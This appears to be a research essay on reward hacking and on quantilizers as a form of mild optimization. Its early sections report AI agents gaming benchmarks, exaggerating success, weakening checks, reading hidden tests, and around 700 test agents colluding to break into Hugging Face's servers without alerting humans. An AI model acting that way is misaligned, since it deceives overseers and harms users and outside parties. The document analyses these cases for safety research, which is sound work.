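Some of the other conduct is harder to call atypical. SWE-bench Pro asks agents to repair faults in software and scores them on whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution rather than working one out. This defeats the purpose of the benchmark, but programmers routinely look up existing repairs, and an employer would usually want them to. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands that agents could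 use to reach outside code, the agents tried other commands, as a programmer with a deadline might well do.

Agents also cheat in ordinary work. Rogero describes a study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and classed the conduct as severe in nearly 2 per cent of sessions. The users wanted working code, but users often have little evidence of what an agent did beyond its own account. Human contractors sometimes exaggerate too, so a filter based on typical human conduct might let much of this through. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both used deception and went beyond the task's scope. METR looks for such cases, so the list does not show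 how common they are.

In a harmless case from 2026, OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" persona, using an automated judge of nerdiness that happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on some of the resulting answers, and several models began to mention goblins excessively. This raises a different difficulty for restricting an agent to typical actions. A human writer with a nerdy style might easily mention a goblin, so each answer could look typical, and the fault would show only in how often goblins appeared.

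Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third study he cites found the opposite. He is more confident that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. He also reports that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions, so a low cheating rate on easy tests is not very reassuring.

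### How cheating distorts the measurement of ability

METR summarises a system's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task the system can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The intended task was to solve a series of software problems under the stated rules, and the proxy was the score on each problem.

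METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defined cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and on another it obtained hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts.

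| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting the attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the problems honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of competing models.

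The human comparison from 2025 suggests that people would rarely have done what Sol did, though METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how much a model cheats. METR found it mildly reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

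### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The intended task was this break-in, and the proxy for it was a pass from an automated scorer. The benchmark's creators estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40 per cent of the targets impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

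METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the episode. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. They expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they did not simply submit the flags. OpenAI ran no such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks. The agents spent days looking for ways round the check they expected, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

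METR concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Much of the evidence comes from an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent were primarily trying to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 per cent were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. AI systems classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of Sol and the rest were copies of an internal research model. The broad finding is probably right, since the agents discussed the scorer at great length, but the percentages are rough.

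The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue. A few avoided particular steps on ethical grounds, and one declined to join the attack at all. METR's search found no agent that tried to alert a human and only a handful that considered it.

A human security tester given an impossible assignment would most likely have reported that it was impossible. It would be extremely rare for a tester to break into another company to study the marking system, and doing so would risk prison. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Whether the conduct counts as typical therefore depends on whether the agents are compared with human experts or with other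 copies of the same model.

Most recorded reward hacking has done little damage. In 2025, METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)" and thought the situations in which it could do substantial harm were rather contrived. Thirteen months later, the attack on Hugging Face gave the agents access to a real company's private records. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development of advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards.

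### Whether the systems had terminal goals

These cases do not establish that the agents had high scores as their terminal goal. The creatures that fell over had no goal at all. Evolution kept them because they scored well, and they would have fallen over even if no one had been scoring them.

The language models' behavior is harder to interpret. Unlike the CoastRunners system in training, o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and that the tendency carried over to similar tasks. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that did not exist. This could be a mistaken attempt to raise its score, but it could equally be a habit that appears whenever a task resembles its training.

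There is some evidence for a more general aim. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with what an automated grader would score highly. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. A habit of using a few particular tricks would not explain that very well. Even so, a strong preference in one experiment does not show that a system has a fixed goal it would pursue in every situation.

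The attack on Hugging Face also fits poorly with the idea that each agent was maximizing its own score. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to end their chance of passing so that others could learn from the results. Some of these agents thought they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. But others gave up time and took risks to help agents they called their peers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. If so, the attack could have come from several trained tendencies acting together rather than from a single terminal goal.

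A tendency to exploit scores can be dangerous even in a system without a terminal goal, because it may spread to other behaviour. Rogero reports that when Anthropic's models learned to reward hack in training, they also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

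## How a quantilizer filters actions

*Superintelligence* and the work that followed it led designers to look for an agent that tries fairly hard and then stops. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. The AI should paint one car and stop, without filling the galaxy with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The quantilizer is one proposal for achieving this behavior, called mild optimization. A simpler proposal is to tell the AI what counts as good enough.

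### Why "good enough" fails as a rule

Putting the limit in the goal fails for the same reason the fixed cancer target did, because a maximizer keeps trying to make success more certain. If the AI scored 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, it would prefer a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999. It might paint a spare car, then guard both, then act against anyone who might repaint them. Arbital points out that if using a little more energy always makes success a little more certain, such an AI will use all the energy it can reach.

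A penalty for side effects has a similar weakness. An AI told to paint the car while changing as little else as possible would try as hard as it could to minimize its side effects. That much effort might well expose even a subtle flaw in how side effects are measured. Arbital therefore recommends an AI that keeps its impact fairly low but doesn't try hard to reduce it further.

The limit can instead go in the rule for choosing, as it does in a satisficer. This permits mild plans but, as in the cancer example, does not exclude extreme ones. With a threshold of 0.95, a satisficer could accept a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of a pink car, however extreme its methods.

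These two kinds of limit lead to different behaviour when the agent can gamble. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter considers an agent that wants nine paperclips. If it accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine, it can accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is ten. If its goal is capped at nine paperclips, it would reject that gamble and make nine as reliably as it could, which recreates the problem with the pink car.

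The post argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, so it should do at least as well as the satisficer. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is easier.

Several commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change anything. That seems right, but one of them also described a case in which a satisficer below its threshold has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to reach it. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5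 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would turn down the nine and get ten, which would raise her expected total to exactly nine. If Sally could settle her whole strategy in advance, she would not need to rewrite herself, but she would already be behaving like a maximizer.

A satisficer could also leave its own code alone and build a separate maximizer to do the work. Arbital adds that the same thing can happen on a small scale throughout an AI's reasoning, since at many steps it is just as easy to take the highest-ranking option as a random good one. A satisficer approves of its own way of choosing, but it has no objection to others. (MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if γ made that step atypical.)

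Some later designs replace the threshold with an exact target. In the simplest design in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, the agent makes the expected value of a variable equal a given number. This removes the incentive to overshoot, but the target alone does not rule out harmful methods. With the figures given earlier, an AI could meet a target of an expected 30 per cent fall in cancer cases by spreading heart disease with a probability of 42 per cent and otherwise doing nothing, since 0.42 × 72 is about 30.

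All these rules restrict the score but not the method. A quantilizer also uses the probability that a trusted source would take each action.

### The algorithm

MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) lists the three ingredients of Taylor's definition: a base distribution γ, a fraction q and a way of ranking actions, such as the proxy score U.

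1. Take γ, which gives the probability that the trusted source would take each action.
2. Rank the actions by their expected U.
3. Work down from the top of the ranking, adding up the γ probabilities, and stop when the total reaches q. Discard everything below that point.
4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to γ, and carry it out.

The fraction q is a share of probability rather than of the number of actions, which stops an AI from filling the top of the list with trivial variations on one plan. If experts would choose some version of the heart disease plan one time in 100,000, listing a thousand versions only divides that probability among them. If the quantilizer instead counted plans and gave each an equal chance, listing a thousand versions would make the plan a thousand times more likely.

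Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal version. The threshold M is the lowest score that the trusted source would exceed with a probability of at most q. The quantilizer's probability of taking an action a that scores above M is

Q(a) = γ(a) / q

Actions below the threshold get a probability of zero. The action at the threshold gets the remaining probability, so that the total is 1. Carey orders tied actions arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the threshold in nearly the same way and also assigns probability in proportion to the base distribution.

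Dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. It also means no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, which is the basis for Taylor's general limit on harm.

At q = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the trusted source, so the proxy score has no effect. As q approaches 0, only the best-scoring action remains, and the agent becomes a maximizer that can choose only actions to which γ gives some probability. An unrestricted maximizer could also do things that no expert would ever do. For values of q in between, MIRI describes the agent as a "compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer".

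The last step must be a random draw, because an agent that took the best action in the top 1 per cent of γ would be a maximizer again. Arbital explains the value of the draw by imagining an adversary who can make any outcome very bad, provided it was already improbable. The adversary could easily defeat an agent that aimed at one improbable outcome, so a quantilizer aims at a range of good outcomes and leaves to chance which one occurs.

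A quantilizer keeps atypical actions rare but does not forbid them. Any action with some probability under γ and a high enough score remains possible. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick will very probably be sound, even though nobody has found and removed the rotten one. Not having to find each bad plan first is an advantage over patching a goal one plan at a time.

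Ranking actions by score gives no protection against a perverse plan that scores highest. The plan stays in the top fraction q however small q is, and lowering q removes sound actions that could have been chosen instead. A quantilizer is therefore always at least as likely as the trusted source γ to choose that plan. It is safe only to the extent that γ makes the plan very improbable and q is large enough to keep it that way.

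### The cancer plan at different values of q

The following figures are invented and use a new scale. Suppose γ describes how health officials choose plans to reduce cancer. They choose a plan that scores 1, such as a leaflet campaign, 90 per cent of the time, and one that scores 5, such as a modest extension of screening, 9 per cent of the time. In 0.999 per cent of cases, they choose an excellent programme that scores 20. In the remaining 0.001 per cent, they choose a plan that scores 100, which is to raise the rate of another fatal illness. Only this last plan has a hidden cost, which is 10,000.

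At q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the perverse plan and the excellent programmes, because their probabilities add up to exactly 1 per cent. Dividing by 0.01 gives the perverse plan a probability of 0.1 per cent and the excellent programmes 99.9 per cent. The average score is 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 100 = 20.08. Subtracting the expected hidden harm, 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, leaves about 10.1.

| Fraction q | Chance of the perverse plan | Average score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus hidden cost |
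|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 100,000 | 1.55 | 0.1 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 20.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 20.8 | 100 | −79 |
| Maximizer | Certain | 100 | 10,000 | −9,900 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the expected hidden cost by ten, but the benefit depends on which plans the cut removes. Going from q = 1 to q = 0.1 removes the leaflet campaigns, which adds about 5 points to the average score and 0.9 to the expected cost. Going to q = 0.01 removes the modest extensions of screening, which adds about 13.6 points to the score and 9 to the cost. No poor plans remain by then, so going to q = 0.001 removes nine-tenths of the excellent programmes, which adds only 0.7 points to the score and 90 to the cost.

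The best value of q in this example is exactly 0.01, where the quantilizer discards every mediocre plan and keeps every excellent one. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year as his paper, Carey writes that quantilization is best when there is a "sweet-spot" of actions that are fairly common and clearly better than imitation, and that otherwise imitation is best. If all plans had the same score, for example, a smaller q would only add risk. The designers could safely make q as small as they liked if there were no hidden cost in γ.

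The excellent programmes are common enough here because officials would choose one about 1,000 times as often as the perverse plan. The result also depends on how harmful the perverse plan is. If its hidden harm were 100,000 instead of 10,000, imitation would be worth about 0.55 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 about −3.5, so imitation would be the best choice. Making the perverse plan ten times as common would have nearly the same effect.

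Designers would have trouble finding the best value of q by experiment, because they would see the score but not the hidden cost. *Embedded Agency* calls the setting a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the cancer example, halving q from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the average score from 20.1 to 20.2, while the plans' real worth falls from 10.1 to about 0.2.

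Trial runs might not help much either. If developers sampled 100 plans from the quantilizer with q = 0.01 and checked each one carefully, they would have a 90 per cent chance of not seeing the perverse plan. They could conclude that the system was safe and reduce q further.

Choosing q by the averages in the table also involves a moral judgment that a better average result can justify a higher chance of mass death. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the best average result, but it has one chance in 1,000 of causing mass death, a hundred times the risk from the officials themselves. Many people would not accept that risk for a better cancer programme. They could give the deaths a larger hidden cost, which would raise the best q, or set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster and ignore the averages.

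### Penalties and narrower bands

A more familiar way to combine optimization with imitation is to score each action, subtract points if it is atypical, and pick the action with the highest total. Carey warns in the post that such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action. If that action does enormous hidden harm, its probability under γ offers no protection, because the agent takes it every time.

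The cancer figures illustrate the problem, if each of the four groups counts as a single plan. The penalty is a weight multiplied by how far the natural logarithm of the plan's probability falls below zero. With a weight of 5, the perverse plan loses about 58 of its 100 points and still wins easily. With a weight of 10 it loses about 115, and the leaflet campaign wins. The change happens at a weight of about 8.7, and there is no weight at which the agent would choose the excellent programme. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it 999 times in 1,000. (A KL penalty spreads the agent's choices over many actions, so it does not have this particular fault.)

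An agent could also discard the very top of the ranking, where the perverse plan appears in the table. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, lists a 2023 post that asks why quantilizers do not do this. In the cancer example, an agent that skipped the top 0.1 per cent of γ and drew from the next 1 per cent would never choose the perverse plan, and its choices would be worth 18.5 on average instead of 10.1.

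Skipping the top works here because the example puts all the harm there. Designers who knew that much about a real problem could probably exclude the harmful plan directly. If a harmful plan scored 19 instead of 100, skipping the top would keep it and discard some of the best programmes. When the harm could be anywhere, a lower band of the same width is no safer in the worst case than the top one, and it has a lower average score. Skipping the top is still reasonable for someone who believes the most extreme scores are usually errors, as they were in the heavy-tailed example, but it requires an assumption about where the harm is, which an ordinary quantilizer does not.

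The filter makes brilliant actions rare along with terrible ones. A cure for cancer that hardly any expert would try is improbable under γ, just as the heart disease plan is. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that used human play as its base distribution would have made AlphaGo's Move 37, a one-in-10,000 choice for a human, at most one time in 100. A similar concern about the long run, described on Arbital, is that if a very good future is currently improbable, a quantilizer would tend to choose policies that fall short of it.

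### Sampling actions instead of listing them

Nobody could list every possible health policy with its probability, so the four steps are impractical as written. But developers do not need the list if they have a system that imitates the trusted source, because each of its outputs is a random draw from γ. They can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 plans, scoring them all, and picking one of the ten best at random.

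In the cancer example, the approximation leaves the chance of the perverse plan at 1 in 1,000. It lowers the average score, because 1,000 draws will often include fewer than ten excellent programmes, and a plan that scores 5 then takes a place in the top ten. After subtracting the hidden cost, the result is about 8.2 instead of 10.1. Larger samples bring it closer to 10.1. Developers could also use one large sample to estimate the threshold score, then draw new plans one at a time until one reaches it. With q = 0.01, this would take an average of 100 draws per decision.

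Best-of-N is simpler and takes less computation. The system draws N plans and carries out the one with the highest score. It maximizes only over the plans it drew, which will seldom include a plan that is very rare under γ. In this example, with 100 draws, the chance of the perverse plan is about 1 in 1,000, the same as for the exact quantilizer. But 37 per cent of the time none of the 100 plans will score above 5, so the average result after hidden cost is only about 4.6, less than half what the exact quantilizer achieves.

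A quantilizer needs more samples as q falls. With q = 0.0001, it would have to draw about 10,000 plans and predict the effects of each to find one acceptable plan. Jermyn thinks the method takes a lot of computation for what it offers. He also doubts that it offers much, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the imitating system it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful.

The table partly supports this, because the score and the risk rise together, though at different rates. As q falls from 1 to 0.01, the average score rises thirteenfold and the risk a hundredfold. The plans' real worth still rises sevenfold, because the risk started out so small. Whether the extra power is worth the extra danger depends on these numbers, which the designers would not know in a real case.

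LessWrong's index describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor said that how to train one is an open problem. Sampling avoids the need for special training when a system can draft and score possible actions, such as written plans or short pieces of code, before carrying any of them out. It helps much less when the agent has to act to find out what its options are.

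## The bound on harm and what it assumes

Designers can calculate an upper limit on a quantilizer's expected hidden harm without knowing which actions are harmful. They need to know only how much hidden harm the trusted source's own actions do on average. Taylor proved this bound and also proved that no other way of choosing actions can offer the same protection and score higher.

### Proving the bound

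Let k be the average hidden cost of an action drawn from γ. If no action has a negative hidden cost, a quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most k/q. MIRI gives two examples: with q = 0.1, the average hidden cost is at most 10 times that of following γ, and with q = 0.01, at most 100 times.

The proof starts from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Actions above the threshold score get a probability of exactly γ(a)/q, and actions below it get zero, so both meet this limit. The action at the threshold gets the remaining probability, and Carey proves that it meets the limit too. That action and those ranked above it have a total probability of at least q under γ, so dividing their probabilities by q gives a total of at least 1. The remaining probability only has to bring the total up to 1, so the threshold action gets at most γ(a)/q.

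The rest is addition. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and Σ means a sum over all actions, then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = k/q

In the cancer example, k is 0.1, because officials choose a plan with a hidden cost of 10,000 one time in 100,000. At q = 0.01 the bound is 10, which equals the quantilizer's expected cost. The bound is usually looser than this. If every plan instead had a hidden cost of 0.1, k would still be 0.1 and the bound would still be 10, but the quantilizer's expected cost would be only 0.1. The expected harm reaches k/q only if all the harmful actions are among those the quantilizer keeps.

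Designers who don't know what cost to assign a catastrophe can use the same proof to bound its probability. They set c to 1 for any action that causes a catastrophe and to 0 for every other action. The average cost is then the probability of catastrophe, so the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to cause one as an agent that samples its actions from γ.

The bound fails if hidden costs can be negative, meaning that some actions do good that the score leaves out. Suppose officials choose each of two plans half the time, one with a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other with a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, so the formula would give a bound of zero. But if the harmful plan has the higher score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose it every time.

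### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose a designer picks some other rule for choosing actions, and an adversary who knows the rule then decides where the hidden cost lies. The adversary can distribute the cost freely as long as its average over γ is k. The adversary's best move is to put all the cost on the action whose probability under the rule is the largest multiple of its probability under γ.

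For example, a rule might take some action 50 per cent of the time, while γ would take it only 1 per cent of the time. The adversary gives that action a cost of 100k and every other action a cost of zero. The average cost under γ is still k, but under the rule it is 50k, because the rule makes the action 50 times as likely.

A rule can therefore guarantee harm of at most k/q only if it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The highest-scoring rule within that limit is a quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next best, until it has used up all the probability. The rule in the example has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.02, so it cannot have a higher average score.

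If a rule sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under γ, it has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that action as harmful as they like without changing k.

The theorem also covers best-of-N, which can select an action only if it is among the N draws. The chance of that is at most N times the action's probability under γ. The average cost of best-of-N is therefore at most N × k, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and its average score is no higher than that quantilizer's.

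A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less well than a quantilizer does, because it restricts how far the agent departs from γ on average, not how much it favours any one action. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from γ of about 4.6. Another agent with the same divergence could choose the perverse cancer plan about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the quantilizer.

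The adversary represents the designer's ignorance. The theorem matters only to designers who know nothing about the hidden cost except its average over γ and that it is never negative. Designers who know more can do better, for instance by excluding a plan they know to be harmful. Real harm also need not fall in the worst possible place. It does in the cancer case, because the same deaths produce both the plan's score and its harm, so the worst case is a realistic one to plan for.

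### Treating the score as an estimate

In a January 2016 post, Taylor described quantilizers as a response to Goodhart's law. In this second version, U estimates everything people care about, not just part of it. The designers know only that the estimate is fairly accurate for typical actions, meaning that its average absolute error over γ is at most k. The agent can take an action or do nothing, which is worth zero, and it aims for the best result it can guarantee whatever the true values are.

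An adversary choosing the true worths would only make actions worse than their estimates, since making one better would help the agent and use up some of the permitted error. The amount by which an estimate exceeds the true worth then behaves like a hidden harm that is never negative and averages at most k, so the earlier theorem applies. The best cautious response is a quantilizer with some value of q, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a result above zero.

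Unlike the first version, this one allows an action to be better than its score. In the two-plan example, the average size of the error is 1,000 instead of zero, so at q = 0.5 the bound is 2,000 and the harmful plan does not violate it. But the assumption about γ is stricter, because hidden benefits now count as errors instead of cancelling hidden harms.

### Carey's three cases

Carey considers designers who know less about what the score leaves out. He adds to the score an unstated reward, which is negative for hidden harm and positive for hidden benefit. He also assumes that people demonstrate whatever they fail to state, so the unstated reward averages at least −k over γ. The best strategy then depends on how large the hidden benefits and harms can be.

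**Capped benefits.** If no action has an unstated benefit greater than b, some quantilizer still has the best guarantee (counting imitation as a quantilizer with q = 1). Its result is at least

average score − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q

Taylor's original bound is the case where b is zero. The extra term arises because the adversary can assign a benefit of b to every action the quantilizer discards, then add more harm to the actions the quantilizer keeps without lowering the average over γ.

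That term can be very large. Suppose an unstated benefit in the cancer example could be as large as 1, only the score of a leaflet campaign. At q = 0.01, the greatest possible expected loss rises from 10 to 109, and the guaranteed result falls from about 10 to about −89. Imitation still guarantees 1.45 and becomes the best choice. A small q therefore makes sense only if the designers are confident that the discarded actions had almost no unstated benefits.

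**Capped losses.** If unstated losses have a limit but unstated benefits do not, Carey concludes that either imitation or maximization has the best guarantee. The adversary can give every action the quantilizer keeps the maximum loss, and offset those losses in the average by putting huge benefits on the actions it discards. The quantilizer is then guaranteed only its average score minus the maximum loss. A maximizer can also suffer the maximum loss, but it starts from a higher score.

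Carey's formal theorem states that no strategy can have a better guarantee than imitation, or a better one than maximization. His proof supports only the weaker claim that no strategy can beat the better of the two. If no cancer plan could have an unstated loss greater than 5, the maximizer would be guaranteed 95, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 about 15, and imitation 1.45. The quantilizer would beat imitation, but there would be no reason to use it because the maximizer would do better still.

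A loss limit of 5 would rule out any serious perverse instantiation. With the original loss of 10,000, the maximizer's guarantee is −9,900, and imitation is easily the best choice.

If unstated benefits and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating γ has any guarantee. Any other strategy must take at least one action more often than γ and at least one less often. Suppose γ chooses between two plans equally often, and an agent chooses them 51 and 49 per cent of the time. An adversary could give the first plan a loss of a million and the second a gain of a million. These cancel out on average under γ, but the agent loses 20,000 on average, and the adversary could make this loss as large as they liked.

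An AI that runs many parts of an economy for years probably belongs in this last case, since its actions could have enormous unforeseen effects, good or bad. Ordinary human actions may have such effects too. Delaying an appointment, for example, can change who meets whom and eventually who is born. If typical actions turn out very well or very badly because of such effects, their harms and benefits may roughly cancel under γ, but a quantilizer could keep the harms without the benefits that offset them. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

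Taylor's assumption is more plausible for a narrow task, such as choosing this year's screening programme from a list of proposals. Even there, the quantilizer must not remove rare actions with large unstated benefits. Officials might occasionally fund basic research that does little for cancer but leads to a treatment for another disease. If the score counts only cancer cases, the quantilizer would discard nearly all such research.

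### Adding typicality to the score

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of score and typicality usually settles on a single action, as in the earlier example with penalties. This can cause unlimited loss. In the adversary argument, the possible loss depends on how much more often the agent takes an action than γ does, and an agent that always takes the same action can make that action far more likely than it is under γ.

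Suppose an agent chooses a drug dose from a million possible settings, each equally likely under γ. Every dose is equally typical, so the typicality term makes no difference and the agent picks the dose with the highest score. That dose becomes a million times as likely as it was under γ, and an adversary can raise the agent's average hidden harm to a million times k. The figure rises with the number of settings and has no limit if the dose can vary continuously. Carey notes that this is true of any agent that picks one fixed action from a continuous range. It therefore applies even to an agent that ignores the score and always gives the most typical dose.

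All the published methods Carey knew of in 2019 for combining imitation with reinforcement learning were variations on a weighted sum. Their designers did not intend them to handle a faulty score, and he warns that using them for that purpose can lead to arbitrarily severe losses.

In practice the danger is smaller than in the theorem's worst case. Two almost identical doses of a real drug have almost identical effects, whereas an adversary can make one dose lethal and its neighbours harmless. If designers could group doses by effect, they could measure how much more likely the agent is to pick a given group than γ is, and the ratio would be much lower than a million. Plans and computer programs are harder to group this way, since a small change in a program can completely change what it does.

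### Choosing q without knowing k

Designers who know k can choose q directly. *Embedded Agency* suggests deciding on an acceptable level of expected error, r, and setting q to k/r. With k = 0.1 and r = 10, q is 0.01. But the paper asks how anyone would estimate k or decide on r.

Taylor's second version doesn't need r, because the best q is the one with the highest guaranteed result. Designers can find it by starting at the top of the ranking and adding actions as long as the next action's score is higher than the result guaranteed so far. In the cancer example, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 is guaranteed 10.1 and the next plan scores 5, so they should stop there. With other values of k, they would stop elsewhere.

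| What the designers believe k to be | Their best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0008 | q = 0.00001, which always takes the perverse plan |
| 0.0008 to 0.15 | q = 0.01 |
| 0.15 to 0.55 | q = 0.1 |
| 0.55 to 1.55 | Imitation |
| Above 1.55 | Do nothing |

The true value of k is 0.1. Designers who guessed 0.2 would choose q = 0.1 and get a result of 5.5 instead of 10.1, which is disappointing but harmless. Designers who guessed 0.0005 would choose the perverse plan every time. Underestimating k is therefore much worse than overestimating it.

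Past records tend to make k look too low. As with trial runs of the quantilizer, designers who studied 10,000 decisions by health officials would probably find no perverse plan, and might conclude that k was zero. But if something has not happened in n independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). For 10,000 decisions, that is 3 in 10,000. With a hidden cost of 10,000, k could then be as high as 3, and doing nothing is the best choice in the table. Showing that k was below 0.15 would take about 200,000 harmless decisions, and few fields have that many comparable decisions on record.

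Even this calculation assumes that the designers know how bad the worst outcome is. If some plan could cause harm of a billion on the same scale, a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing it would add 1 to k, and no realistic set of records could rule out a chance that small. The bound of k/q would still be correct, but nobody would know whether it was small enough to be reassuring.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) faces the same difficulty in a more general setting. It assumes that some function bounds the score's error at each distance from a baseline policy, and derives a bound on how much the score can overstate the worth of any policy within a given distance. If scores and true rewards are both bounded, such a function always exists, because it can equal the largest possible error everywhere. But a bound that loose is no help, so designers still need information about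 how errors grow as a system moves away from the baseline.

Designers do not need to estimate k if a relative guarantee is enough. If they decide that the risk from human officials is acceptable, and that ten times that risk would be too, they might set q to 0.1. This is probably the most sensible use of the bound, provided that people have knowingly accepted the original risk. They may never have considered a one-in-100,000 chance that an official will choose mass death, so their tolerance of it does not show that they would accept a higher one.

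The agent could also set its own threshold as it learns about its environment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open question under what circumstances designers could define such an agent.

### Whether a quantilizer is just a weak maximizer

Critics have objected that a quantilizer is no better than a maximizer restricted to very short outputs. Picking one option out of 1/q takes log₂(1/q) bits, or about 6.6 bits when q is 0.01. They argue that a maximizer limited to that many bits of output, plus a small constant, would score about as well as the quantilizer. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had not found that satisfactory, so the critics see no advance.

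Suppose a quantilizer keeps one strategy in 2ⁿ, and a fixed program generates a long list of random strategies from the same base distribution. About one strategy in 2ⁿ on the list will be good enough for the quantilizer to keep, so the first of these will probably appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. Specifying its position takes about n bits, so a maximizer with slightly more than n bits can specify that strategy, or a better one if it finds one.

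A quantilizer's performance also has a lower bound if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions. Any strategy that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of at least roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly below that will do at least as well as the best such strategy.

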